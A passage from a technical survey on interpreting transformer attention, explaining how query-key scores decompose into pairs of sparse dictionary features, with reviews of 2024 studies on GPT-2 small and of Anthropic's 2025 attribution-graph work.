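The last two parts don't contain $x_j$, so they are the same for every source at a given destination and cancel in the softmax. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this on trained models. When they replaced all the key biases in RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%. The same change to the query biases lowered it to 70.1%.

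The query bias adds a term to the score that depends on the source but not the destination. It gives the head a standing preference for certain tokens that no feature at the destination explains. Ge and colleagues found that the head behind their square-bracket feature attends to brackets regardless of the current token, and they attributed this mainly to a bias interacting with the bracket features.

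On the key side, 22 of the 484 terms contain the dictionary's own bias $b$. These terms would cancel if layer normalisation rescaled every source by the same factor, but the factor varies between positions, so they cancel only approximately.

#### The ratio of two weights

Dividing one pattern weight by another removes the denominator of the softmax, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k) .$$

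This difference in scores is again bilinear, now in the destination vector and the difference between the two source vectors. A list of feature pairs can therefore explain exactly why a head scores position $j$ higher than position $k$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the same difference to study head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the paper subtracts the head's score on the first mention of the subject from its score on the indirect object, and splits the result into contributions from earlier components on both the query and key sides. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* notes that this also works for pairs of dictionary features.

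The feature pairs that contribute most to either of two scores may not be the ones that explain the difference between them. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 5 and "John" a score of 4, and a feature for names in general contributes 4 to each. The name feature is the largest contributor to both scores, but it doesn't explain why the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John". The remaining difference of 1 does, and it makes the weight on "Mary" about 2.7 times the weight on "John". If "store" has a score of 0, the name feature largely explains why the head attends more to either name than to "store". An explanation of where a head attends therefore needs an alternative token for comparison, and a prompt of 100 tokens has up to 99 of them.

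Kamath and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their method. Their lists cover every position and include negative contributions, so they contain the information about competitors, but a person has to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

Liu and Deng point out that sources compete for each destination's attention because its weights sum to one, but destinations don't compete for a source. Many later positions can therefore each give nearly all their attention to the same source. This is why comparing scores within one destination's row explains the attention pattern, while comparing different destinations' scores for the same source doesn't.

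#### Variation that does not matter

The softmax also makes many differences between scores have little effect on the attention weights. If a destination has three sources with scores of 8, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.9993. Raising one of the low scores by 3 lowers that weight only to 0.993. If the scores are 8, 7 and 0 instead, the first weight is 0.73, and raising the middle score by 3 lowers it to 0.12.

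Variation among scores far below the highest one hardly affects the attention pattern. Researchers call this *attention-irrelevant variance*. A dictionary trained to reconstruct queries and keys accurately has to use part of its capacity to represent it, because ordinary reconstruction error weights all deviations equally. It can also make a list of pairs sorted by size misleading, since a pair that lowers a score from −5 to −15 ranks far above one that determines which of two other positions with close scores gets more attention.

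Whether a variation matters depends on the prompt. If an intervention removes the feature behind the top score of 8, the two low scores determine the whole pattern, and a researcher who discarded them as noise would mispredict the result.

Liu and Deng's experiments show that the size of a feature's direction in the residual stream is a poor guide to its effect on attention. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they selected features whose weights suggested a specialised role in queries. They removed each one on a prompt where it was active and measured how much the next layer's attention row changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. They compared this with the effect of removing a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but whose weights suggested no special role in attention. Removing the specialised feature typically changed the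 row about 100 times as much.

### Position and bias

In GPT-2 small, the model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so information about position sits in the residual stream and can appear among the features. Many newer models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which add nothing to the stream. The head rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and the score becomes

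$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{\tau}\, W_K\, x_j, \qquad \tau = i - j,$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation determined by the distance $\tau$. The weight of a feature pair is now $d_u^\top W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K d_v$, so each pair has a different weight for every distance.

In a head with only two dimensions and a rotation of 30 degrees per token, suppose a query feature and a key feature point in the same direction and have a weight of 1 at distance zero. Their weight is then 0.87 at distance 1, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. The same two features, equally active, therefore raise the attention score at distance 1 and lower it at distance 6. Real heads have many such planes rotating at different speeds, so the weight of a pair is a sum of waves with different frequencies.

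Bushnaq and colleagues observed this in their trained model. One query piece and one key piece, each active on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and in several heads this interaction is strongest at longer distances. A list of active features would be almost identical at every position here, because the first pair is nearly always active. The rotation selects the previous token, and no feature in the residual stream represents that rotation.

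RoPE can also make the key bias affect the attention pattern. Without RoPE, the bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it cancels in the softmax. If the model rotates the key after adding the bias, the bias contributes $(W_Q x_i)^\top R_\tau\, b_K$, which varies with distance. Namazifar and colleagues' proof that the key bias cancels covers attention without this rotation.

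One can still keep a single fixed matrix per head. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes a rewriting that shifts each token's vector to absorb the biases, then applies a position-dependent map to absorb the rotation. It requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to be numerically well behaved, which they are in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The rewriting simplifies the code and allows the same analysis on all three models. However, it moves the dependence on distance from the matrix into the token vectors, so a feature's direction changes with its position.

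### Every explanation needs two more

A researcher who finds the pair of features behind a high score still has to explain both features. If an earlier attention head carried either one, the researcher also has to explain that head's attention pattern.

In Ge and colleagues' "WebM" example, explaining why the induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M" takes three such stages:

1. The top pairs for the induction head's score combine a "Web" feature at the destination with a feature at the "M" that indicates that the previous token was "Web".
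2. The feature at the "M" comes mainly through head 2 of layer 2, which attends from the "M" to the "Web" before it.
3. That head's high score for the previous token comes from a group of features in the first attention layer, which collect information from the position embeddings.

The chain is short because induction is a simple behaviour and the researchers followed only the main contributors. In general the number of terms multiplies at each stage. Let one earlier head, $h$, write to the destination and another, $h'$, write to the source. With the normalisation factors fixed, their joint contribution to the later score is

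$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} A^{h}_{ik}\, A^{h'}_{jl}\; x_k^\top \big(W^{h}_{OV}\big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\, W^{h'}_{OV}\, x_l .$$

This one score involves two more positions, $k$ and $l$, and two more attention patterns. If each sum runs over 50 positions and each $x$ has 22 parts, the expression has 1.2 million terms. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 60 heads in earlier layers, so there are 3,600 combinations of $h$ and $h'$. Each of the two patterns is also a softmax over further bilinear scores.

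Kamath and colleagues also note that the number of head-to-head paths between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, so five layers allow $13^5$, or about 371,000, combinations of heads, before counting the intermediate token positions.

Error terms make the recursion stop early. On the OV side, an error at the source adds one term for each head and position. In a score, the error on each side multiplies with every part of the other side, so 43 of the 484 terms contain an error. If features supplied 90% of what the head reads on each side, and errors supplied the remaining 10% in the same direction, feature pairs would account for only 81% of the score. The same dictionary can therefore explain less of where a head attends than of what it copies.

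Error terms also have no inputs to trace, so Ge and colleagues remove them before searching for a circuit. Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and found that the heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features there. They could not work out in detail how the model had computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

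### Impossible edges and expensive lists

A linear edge from a feature to a pattern weight cannot exist. Such an edge would change the weight in proportion to any increase in the feature's activation, however large the activation becomes. A pattern weight always lies between 0 and 1, so any edge with a nonzero slope would eventually give an impossible value. On a single prompt, one can still choose numbers that add up to the observed weight, but they don't show what the weight would be at other activations.

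When all scores are 0, the softmax still gives each of $n$ positions a weight of $1/n$, which no feature has produced. AttnLRP's rule for the softmax, which multiplies each input by its gradient, therefore doesn't preserve the total relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* justifies this by treating the nonzero output as a kind of bias.

Feature circuits can handle the ReLU inside each dictionary or transcoder feature, even though it is also nonlinear. When a feature is active, its ReLU passes the sum of its inputs through unchanged, so their contributions add up exactly to the feature's activation. The softmax has no comparable range in which an attention weight equals the sum of contributions to it.

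Ge and colleagues argued against simply freezing attention patterns, because treating part of a nonlinear function as a constant is trivial unless one also explains how that part came about or shows that it barely varies. They instead explained the attention score through pairs of features and then passed it through the softmax, which they considered simple enough not to undermine the explanation. This is reasonable when one position has a clearly higher score than the rest and the feature pairs show why, but it is less convincing when the scores are close, because the explanation then depends on positions whose scores the researcher may not have examined.

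The exact list of pairs for a score is finite, and its terms, including the error terms, add up to the score. The log-ratio of two weights has the same kind of exact, finite list. A researcher can work recursively by freezing the earlier patterns to trace a feature back, then explaining each of those patterns through its own scores. The time and memory required grow quickly with depth, but they are the only limits on how far a researcher can go.

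Finding the shortest list of contributions that reproduces an attention pattern is harder than listing them all. Franco and colleagues split the destination's vector into signals whose contributions add up exactly to the scores before the softmax. They had difficulty identifying the smallest set of signals whose removal would change the pattern, because the effect of removing one signal depends on which others remain and on the competing tokens. Their method therefore recomputes the softmax when it evaluates signals, which gave them much smaller circuits that still had a causal effect on attention.

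## Explaining query-key scores with pairs of features, 2024

The expansion of an attention score into feature pairs is exact, but it explains the score only if a few pairs account for most of it. Several groups tested this in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 small. Some analysed the scores of particular heads with existing dictionaries. Others trained new dictionaries on attention patterns, or took directions from the heads' weights. They often found that a few pairs were enough, but only after a person had chosen which heads to examine.

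### From the copied content to the reason for attending

In the earliest of these analyses, from February 2024, He and colleagues studied their model of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces. Some of the model's heads attend only to the opponent's moves. For one such head in layer 1, they split the score from token 14 to token 13. On the key side, the largest contributions came from the position embedding and from features indicating that token 13 was a white move. On the query side, they came from the position embedding and a feature indicating that token 14 was a black move. The head therefore matches one colour with the other. Position helps because the players normally alternate, so whether a position is odd or even nearly determines the colour.

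These dictionaries were not very sparse. He and colleagues counted about 1,000 active features in each residual stream across all the dictionaries, so the full list for one score has about a million pairs. Anthropic pointed out in its *Circuits Updates — March 2024* that each dictionary had an L0 of roughly 60 to 100 for a stream of only 128 dimensions. In the Anthropic team's experience, the features of such dictionaries tend to have several meanings when they are weakly active. He and colleagues acknowledged that they had explained single scores but not the relative strength of different scores, which determines the attention pattern.

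In May, Ge and colleagues made the score analysis the second half of a longer procedure for GPT-2 small:

1. Start from a logit or a feature and attribute it to earlier features through value paths and transcoders, with the attention patterns frozen.
2. Pick the attention weights that matter most in the resulting circuit, and split their scores into pairs of features.
3. Trace the features in the top pairs back through value paths and transcoders. If another head carried them, return to step 2 for that head.

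This order saves a lot of work because researchers only have to explain the scores of heads that carried something important. But it can miss heads that matter only because they attend somewhere harmless, since those heads contribute little in step 1.

In the "WebM" example, the induction head attends to the first "M" because "Web" features on the query side match features for "the previous token was 'Web'" on the key side. The "Web" features come from the transcoders for layers 0 and 1, which read a single position. The key-side features come from the output of attention layer 2, so this is K-composition described in terms of features.

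The bracket head, head 1 of layer 1, attends to brackets mainly because of a bias, so the explanation of its scores has a feature on only one side. On average, this head carried 84% of what the opening-bracket feature contributed to the feature for text inside brackets. Ge and colleagues write the bias as $b_O$, the usual symbol for an output bias, but they presumably meant the query bias, $b_Q$, because an output bias is added after the attention pattern is computed and cannot affect a score.

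The query bias adds the same amount to an opening bracket's score from every later position, so it doesn't explain why the head's attention to that bracket weakens over the following tokens. Either other terms in the score change with distance, or the bracket's share of attention shrinks as the softmax includes more positions.

### Two orders of the names

Indirect object identification (IOI) prompts come in two orders. One begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and the other "When Mary and John went to the store". Both continue with "John gave the bag to", and the answer to both is "Mary". Ge and colleagues found that largely the same heads take part in both cases, but that the important features are different. When John comes first, the circuit works like this:

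1. At "Mary", features for the name combine with a feature for "the previous token was 'and'". Together they mark Mary as the second member of a pair of the form "A and B".
2. At the second "John", an induction feature carries the information that "and" followed the first "John". It also raises the logit of "and", although "and" doesn't come next here.
3. At "to", a feature that looks for a person or thing to mention next takes in this information. It makes the query look for the name after "and".
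4. In the name-mover heads, this query feature matches the feature at "Mary" from step 1. The heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name.

This mechanism cannot work when Mary comes first, because "Mary" then stands before "and", and nothing the model computes at a token can depend on later text. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for people or things that seem central when the text first mentions them. The second "John" carries the information that the first "John" ended an "A and B" pair, and the query at the final position matches the central-entity feature. This match is less specific, because the feature at "Mary" contains no information about the "and". If the text mentioned another central entity before Mary, that entity would match as well.

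Ge and colleagues called this interpretation greatly simplified and non-rigorous. It is based on one example in each order, and the description of the central-entity feature came from GPT-4.

A month later, Kissane and colleagues examined part of the same circuit with different dictionaries and 100 prompts. They followed one path, from the output of attention layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the query of name-mover head 9.9. If $y$ is the layer 5 output that head 8.6 moves to the end of the prompt, and $x$ is the residual stream at the position that head 9.9 might attend to, the path contributes

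$$\big(W_{OV}^{8.6}\, y\big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x$$

to the score, apart from normalisation and the pattern weight of head 8.6. They expanded $y$ with their layer 5 dictionary and $x$ with a dictionary for the residual stream. The path runs through the weights of head 8.6 itself, so they didn't need their dictionary for layer 8, which had failed on this task.

They looked at the score for the second name in the sentence, which is Mary in one order and John in the other:

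| Order of the names | Second name | Query-side features | Key-side features | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Mary (correct) | Repeated token that first appeared before "and" | Name after "and" | Raises it |
| Mary and John | John (wrong) | Repeated token that first appeared after "and" | Name after "and" | Lowers it |

Wang and colleagues had named the S-inhibition heads for turning attention away from the subject. In the first row, head 8.6 also directs attention to the correct name.

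The eight pairs combine four query-side features with two key-side features. Three of the query-side features are the "and" features that stood out when Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time. The pairs explained 62% of the variance in the path's scores over the 100 prompts, while all the entries with an error term explained only about 15%.

The 62% figure covers only one path into head 9.9, which also receives input from other S-inhibition heads and other layers. The calculation assumes that head 8.6 attends to the second "John", so it explains where head 9.9 attends only given where head 8.6 does. The eight pairs also push the score in opposite directions for the two orders, so some of the variance they explain may be just the difference between the orders. They could be worse at predicting how scores vary among prompts of the same order.

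The agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than the percentage. Using separately trained dictionaries, both found that head 9.9 or other name movers attend to "Mary" in "John and Mary" through a feature for names after "and". For "Mary and John", Ge and colleagues found a match that raises the score of "Mary", and Kissane and colleagues found one that lowers the score of "John". These findings are compatible because the softmax depends on the difference between the two scores, but it is unclear how much each effect contributes to that difference.

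### Dictionaries trained to reproduce the pattern

The dictionaries in these studies were trained on the residual stream or on layer outputs, so their features weren't necessarily the ones that attention uses. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynroe and Sharkey, mid-2024) described a way to train dictionaries for the query-key (QK) circuit itself. Wynroe and Sharkey wanted to avoid using features to represent variance that is irrelevant to attention, and to learn which query features matter to which key features.

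The first stage trains two transcoders for one layer. Both read the normalised residual stream, and each has 2,400 features. One predicts the queries of all twelve heads and the other predicts their keys. The training loss has four parts:

- the KL divergence between the model's true attention pattern and the pattern from the predicted queries and predicted keys;
- the same divergence for the pattern from the true queries and predicted keys;
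- the same divergence for the pattern from the predicted queries and true keys;
- an $L_{0.5}$ penalty on the feature activations, which pushes small activations towards zero harder than the usual penalty on their sum.

No part of the loss directly penalises errors in the queries or keys, so the transcoders can get a query badly wrong without penalty as long as the attention pattern is right.

The second and third parts mix predicted vectors with true ones, which rules out predictions in arbitrarily rotated coordinates. The first part alone can't rule these out, because rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. The two extra parts also stabilised early training, although Wynroe and Sharkey later said that runs still converged without them, but more slowly and with slightly more error.

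#### Why the largest weights mislead

The two transcoders make it possible to compute the weight of every feature pair in every head, which gives a map of 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million entries. (The post calls the last factor the dimension of a head, which is 64, but its total fits the number of heads.) Wynroe and Sharkey gave two reasons not to simply sort the entries and read the largest. First, a weight assumes that both features have the same standard activation, but one of them may always be weak. Second, two features with a large weight may never occur together in the right order. Such features may even be close together because their overlap does no harm.

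The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* sorts pairs of features in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B by weight, without running the model, and lists the largest. The features come from a dictionary of about 16,000. In head 7, about half of the top pairs match a feature with itself, and many pairs form groups of four. For example, a feature for court proceedings and one for structured data have weights of about 0.32 with themselves and about −0.32 and −0.33 with each other. Such a group would arise if the two features lay at opposite ends of a single direction that the head reads, so the four entries may reflect one property of the head.

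It isn't clear that any of these four weights affects attention much. Court proceedings and structured data probably don't often appear in the same text, so the negative weights would seldom have an effect. If the court feature is active throughout a legal document, its weight with itself adds a similar amount to the score of every source token, and most of that cancels in the softmax. In head 0, the largest positive weight between two different features pairs numerical list patterns with references to surfaces, which suggests no obvious function. According to the post, tables for the output-value (OV) circuits were easier to interpret. The post's weights also leave out the rotary position embeddings, so they hold only at distance zero.

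#### Learning which pairs to keep

The second stage of Wynroe and Sharkey's method deals with both problems by running the model on text. It gives each entry of the map a mask value $m_{uv}$, initially 1, and computes the scores from the masked map alone:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_u \sum_v a_u\, a'_v\; m_{uv}\, M_{uv} .$$

Here $M_{uv}$ is the weight of the pair in a given head, and the formula omits a bias term for simplicity. Training minimises the KL divergence from the true pattern plus an $L_{0.5}$ penalty on the mask. A pair that never occurs, or that only changes scores too low to matter, adds to the penalty without reducing the divergence, so its mask value falls to zero.

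They applied this to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Each transcoder had an L0 between 14 and 20. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 pairs per layer. Replacing the true pattern with the reconstructed one recovered almost all of the performance that the model loses when the pattern is set to zero. They acknowledged that this baseline is easy to beat, because removing the pattern harms the model less than removing other components.

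In a brief trial of ordinary dictionary training, Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves, and needed about 16,000 features for a comparably accurate attention pattern. They hadn't tuned these dictionaries carefully, but a gap that large supports the idea that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention.

The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the transcoders were dead, and the mask can drop every pair that contains a dead feature at no cost. The numbers of live features give the size of the map that was really in use:

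| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Pairs of live features over 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 |

Pairs of live features therefore make up only 0.7% to 2.2% of the full map. Wynroe and Sharkey say the mask removed 80% to 90% of these pairs, though the counts in the table imply at least 89%. That leaves 2,000 to 4,000 pairs per head, which are easy to store but too many for a person to read through.

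They offered two explanations for the dead features. QK circuits may use few features compared with what the residual stream can hold, or training may have been poor because they hadn't restarted dead features, which is a standard technique. The number of live features hardly changed with dictionary size or learning rate, which somewhat favours the first explanation. More query features than key features died in all three layers.

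#### Names, dates and a switch for turning heads off

To test the features on known behaviour, Wynroe and Sharkey looked at two heads from the IOI circuit, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7. The same pair of query and key features explained most of the attention to names in both heads. The key feature is active on names, and it also has a strong weight with another query feature, which is active on titles that should precede a name.

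Head 10.0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggested that this might explain why GPT-2 small has several name movers. Copying a name after a preposition and copying one after a title could be separate tasks divided among the heads.

Some randomly chosen pairs also made sense. In one, the query feature is active on months and the key feature is active on earlier numbers, which could be the day in a date. Many other features and pairs were extremely hard to interpret. Wynroe and Sharkey warned that judging a feature by its strongest examples often produces false positives, and that the risk is probably greater when judging a relationship between two features.

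The map was most useful for interpreting one of the most active query features, whose strongest examples had nothing obvious in common. Many of the features were active far more often than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One of the key features most strongly paired with this query feature is active only on the marker at the start of the text, and several heads used this pair. Heads usually switch off by attending to the first token, so the query feature may be a signal to do so. That would help explain why it is active so often. It would also mean that this default behaviour doesn't come only from biases, unlike the bracket head's preference, which mostly does.

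#### Position, size and the missing other half

Readers of the post raised a problem that the reconstruction figures don't address. GPT-2 small adds position vectors to the residual stream, so a dictionary might learn features that mix position with meaning, such as a kind of word near the beginning of a text. One commenter proposed measuring how much of each feature's activity depends on position alone. If the share is close to 0% or 100% for every feature, the dictionary has separated position from meaning. Another suggested training on pairs of runs with different position offsets, which would remove absolute position from the features, and then adding relative distance to the map as a separate factor.

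The other problem is connecting the feature pairs to what the head copies. One reader proposed decomposing the OV circuit with SAEs on either side of the layer. Wynroe and Sharkey agreed that the OV circuit should be much easier to handle, but they expected difficulty in "stitching together" the QK and OV halves and were unsure how far to treat them as independent. Part of the difficulty is that their key features come from a dictionary made for attention patterns, while a value path starts from features in another dictionary. When a head attends to a name and copies it, the name appears as a separate feature in each dictionary, and the method does not link the two.

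The map's size could also become an obstacle, because the mask has to start from the full map. With dictionaries as large as those of Ge and colleagues, the map for one layer of GPT-2 small would have about 7.2 billion entries.

### Directions from the head's own weights

A dictionary isn't the only way to split a score. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the singular value decomposition of each head's QK matrix. This standard operation finds a set of perpendicular directions $u_k$ on the query side, a matching set $v_k$ on the key side and a strength $\sigma_k$ for each match, so that

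$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j) .$$

There are at most 64 terms, because queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions. (Franco and Crovella append a constant 1 to each vector so that the biases fit in the same formula.) Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction, so there are none of the cross terms that make lists of feature pairs so long. There is also no reconstruction error. The disadvantage is that these directions aren't trained to be interpretable, so someone has to work out a description for each one.

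*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* mentions that other researchers had already used this decomposition to study vision transformers and communication between the layers of language models. In the language-model study, researchers had mostly analysed weights alone and selected one or two directions by hand. Franco and Crovella select directions automatically for each pair of tokens. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and keep the rest as the signal. If the terms are 10, 6, 2, 2, 1 and −5, the last four add up to zero, so the signal is 10 and 6, which add up to the full score of 16.

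On 256 IOI prompts, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The heads differed in ways that suit their roles. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used a single term, while S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six, mostly the same ones from prompt to prompt. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that has to compare the whole identity of two tokens.

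The selection rule makes the lists somewhat shorter than they should be. In the example above, the rule treats the −5 as noise, although it lowers the score by almost a quarter. Franco and Crovella noted that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, and left these terms for later work.

Two controls suggest that the sparsity is real. The numbers were also small on 256 passages of general text, so the effect isn't specific to IOI. The important terms weren't simply those with the largest $\sigma_k$, so the effect doesn't come from a few dominant directions in the matrix. A later study, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), found in Pythia models that the sparsity emerges during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the strengths the same made the sparsity disappear. This supports the view that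 trained heads align these directions with the features they use.

#### An automatic trace between heads

Franco and Crovella went on to trace circuits through scores automatically. Let $o$ be what an earlier head wrote at the destination, and let $S$ be the set of signal terms for the later head's score. The earlier head's contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\;\, u_k \cdot o,$$

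with $v_k$ in place of $u_k$ for what it wrote at the source. The square root divides each strength equally between the two sides. The measure leaves out how strongly the *other* token points along the matching direction, so it ranks earlier heads without giving exact shares of the score.

The trace starts at the three name movers. For each token, it keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the contributions. It then continues from each of these heads that gives more than half of its attention to a single token other than the first.

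The most frequent edges over the 256 prompts connected 21 heads. Of these, 11 belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, which has 16 heads that a trace from these starting points could reach, so precision was 0.52 and recall was 0.69. Some of the ten extra heads may be errors, and the earlier method may have missed others. One of the ten, head 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds both a previous-token head and S-inhibition head 8.6. When Franco and Crovella used the whole residual stream instead of the signal, the trace missed most of the known heads.

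They also tested individual edges by removing the signal from the earlier head's output, or by adding it a second time. With some exceptions, removing the signal lowered the logit difference between the names and adding it raised the difference. These edits were very small, typically changing the vector's length by less than 1%. For comparison, they removed a random selection of the head's other directions.

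Franco and Crovella's trace is the closest that the 2024 work came to an automatic circuit through QK scores, but its nodes are whole heads. It omits MLP layers, so it can't follow a signal to the features that an MLP computed from a token. Franco and Crovella also did little to interpret the signals. In their one example, the strength of the signal that name mover head 9.9 reads at a token cleanly separated names from other words. A feature labelled "name after 'and'" would be more informative, but they left the relationship between their signals and SAE features to future work.

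### Which heads to explain

To split a score into feature pairs, a researcher must first choose a head and two positions. He et al. chose a score that stood out in one attention pattern. Kissane et al. took both heads from the 2022 IOI circuit. Ge et al. picked important heads from a circuit that their program had already found by following value paths. Wynroe and Sharkey's map covers every head in a layer, but it doesn't show which heads matter for a particular output. They also used known IOI heads for their test.

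Dictionary features can help with this choice. In Anthropic's March 2024 updates, Batson, Chen and Jones looked for the heads that an 18-layer model uses to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier work on this task had needed a dataset of about 1,500 athletes. They needed one sentence and an SAE on the residual stream of layer 9:

1. At the token "Jordan", they multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the logit difference between "basketball" and "golf", estimated with a gradient. One feature, which responds to basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard", came out clearly on top.
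2. They passed this feature's direction through the OV circuit of each head and computed how much the result would raise "basketball" over "golf". Many heads had a large effect, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14.
3. They repeated the second step with features for baseball and tennis. The same heads produced words for those sports.

The third step is good evidence that these heads extract a person's sport in general, not just basketball. However, the method ranks heads by what they would write if they attended to "Jordan". The ranking ignores queries, keys and the softmax, so a highly ranked head may attend to other tokens on this prompt. The note doesn't explain any attention scores, though it offers a quick way to find heads whose scores might be worth explaining.

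Choosing heads by hand also affects how far the sparsity results generalise. Most of the heads in these studies had a known role and attended clearly to one token, so one would expect their explanations to be short. Franco and Crovella's test on general text is a partial exception, but there too they counted only cases where a head gave most of its attention to one token. A head that spreads its attention over a whole paragraph might need many more pairs, and its pattern would depend on small differences between many scores.

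None of these methods put feature pairs into an automatically built circuit. Ge and colleagues came close, because their program pruned the value paths in a single backward pass, but they analysed the scores afterwards and kept the results outside the graph. In February 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, still cited the lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token as the reason for studying the space of queries and keys.

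## What attribution graphs lost when they froze attention patterns, 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a way to trace a model's response to a single prompt through its features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models. Like several methods from 2024, it held attention patterns fixed. An open-source version followed, and freezing attention patterns became the default for feature circuits. In July, Kamath and colleagues revisited prompts where the earlier graphs had missed the main step and worked out what the attention heads contributed on those prompts.

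### Linear edges for a single prompt

The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. This shortens the graph, because a feature that would otherwise be repeated across layers needs only one node. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

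The replacement can run without freezing attention. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder with the attention patterns recomputed as usual, and it predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. They froze the patterns because they wanted exact edges. For each prompt they built a *local* replacement model with three changes:

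1. They added back the transcoder's error at every layer and position.
2. They took the attention patterns from the original model's forward pass and treated them as constants.
3. They did the same with the layer normalisation factors.

On that prompt, the local model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. The edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

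$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries the residual stream from the first feature's position at layer $\ell$ to the point where the second feature reads it. It is a sum over paths, each a product with one factor per layer. The factor is the identity if the path stays in the residual stream, and $A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV}$ if it goes through head $h$.

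As in the linear graphs of 2024, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. These exact sums make it possible to prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each edge and divided it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's inputs became shares of 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

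$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

By default, attribution graphs kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which left roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. Such shares of influence are meaningful largely because the edges into a node add up to its input.

### What one edge leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their graphs account for the information that moves between positions but not for why it moves. They chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, and reported many other cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

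An edge between positions lacks two pieces of information. One is which heads carried it. If one head contributes 2.0 to an edge, a chain of two heads contributes 1.5, and another head contributes −0.5, the graph shows only the total, 3.0.

The graphs also don't show why those heads attended where they did. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph contains clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that "National" mainly affects the attention patterns, in which case the graph understates its importance.

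To recover both pieces, Kamath and colleagues recorded how much each head contributed to an edge and split the main heads' scores into contributions from pairs of features. They used this method on four kinds of prompt.

### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The March graph has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. It shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied from that position. Research on two-layer models had explained this part of induction years before, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that one could see their result as "a kind of regression".

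Kamath and colleagues found a circuit with two steps:

1. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the "Aunt" just before it and writes that the last token was "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from query features for first names paired with key features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."
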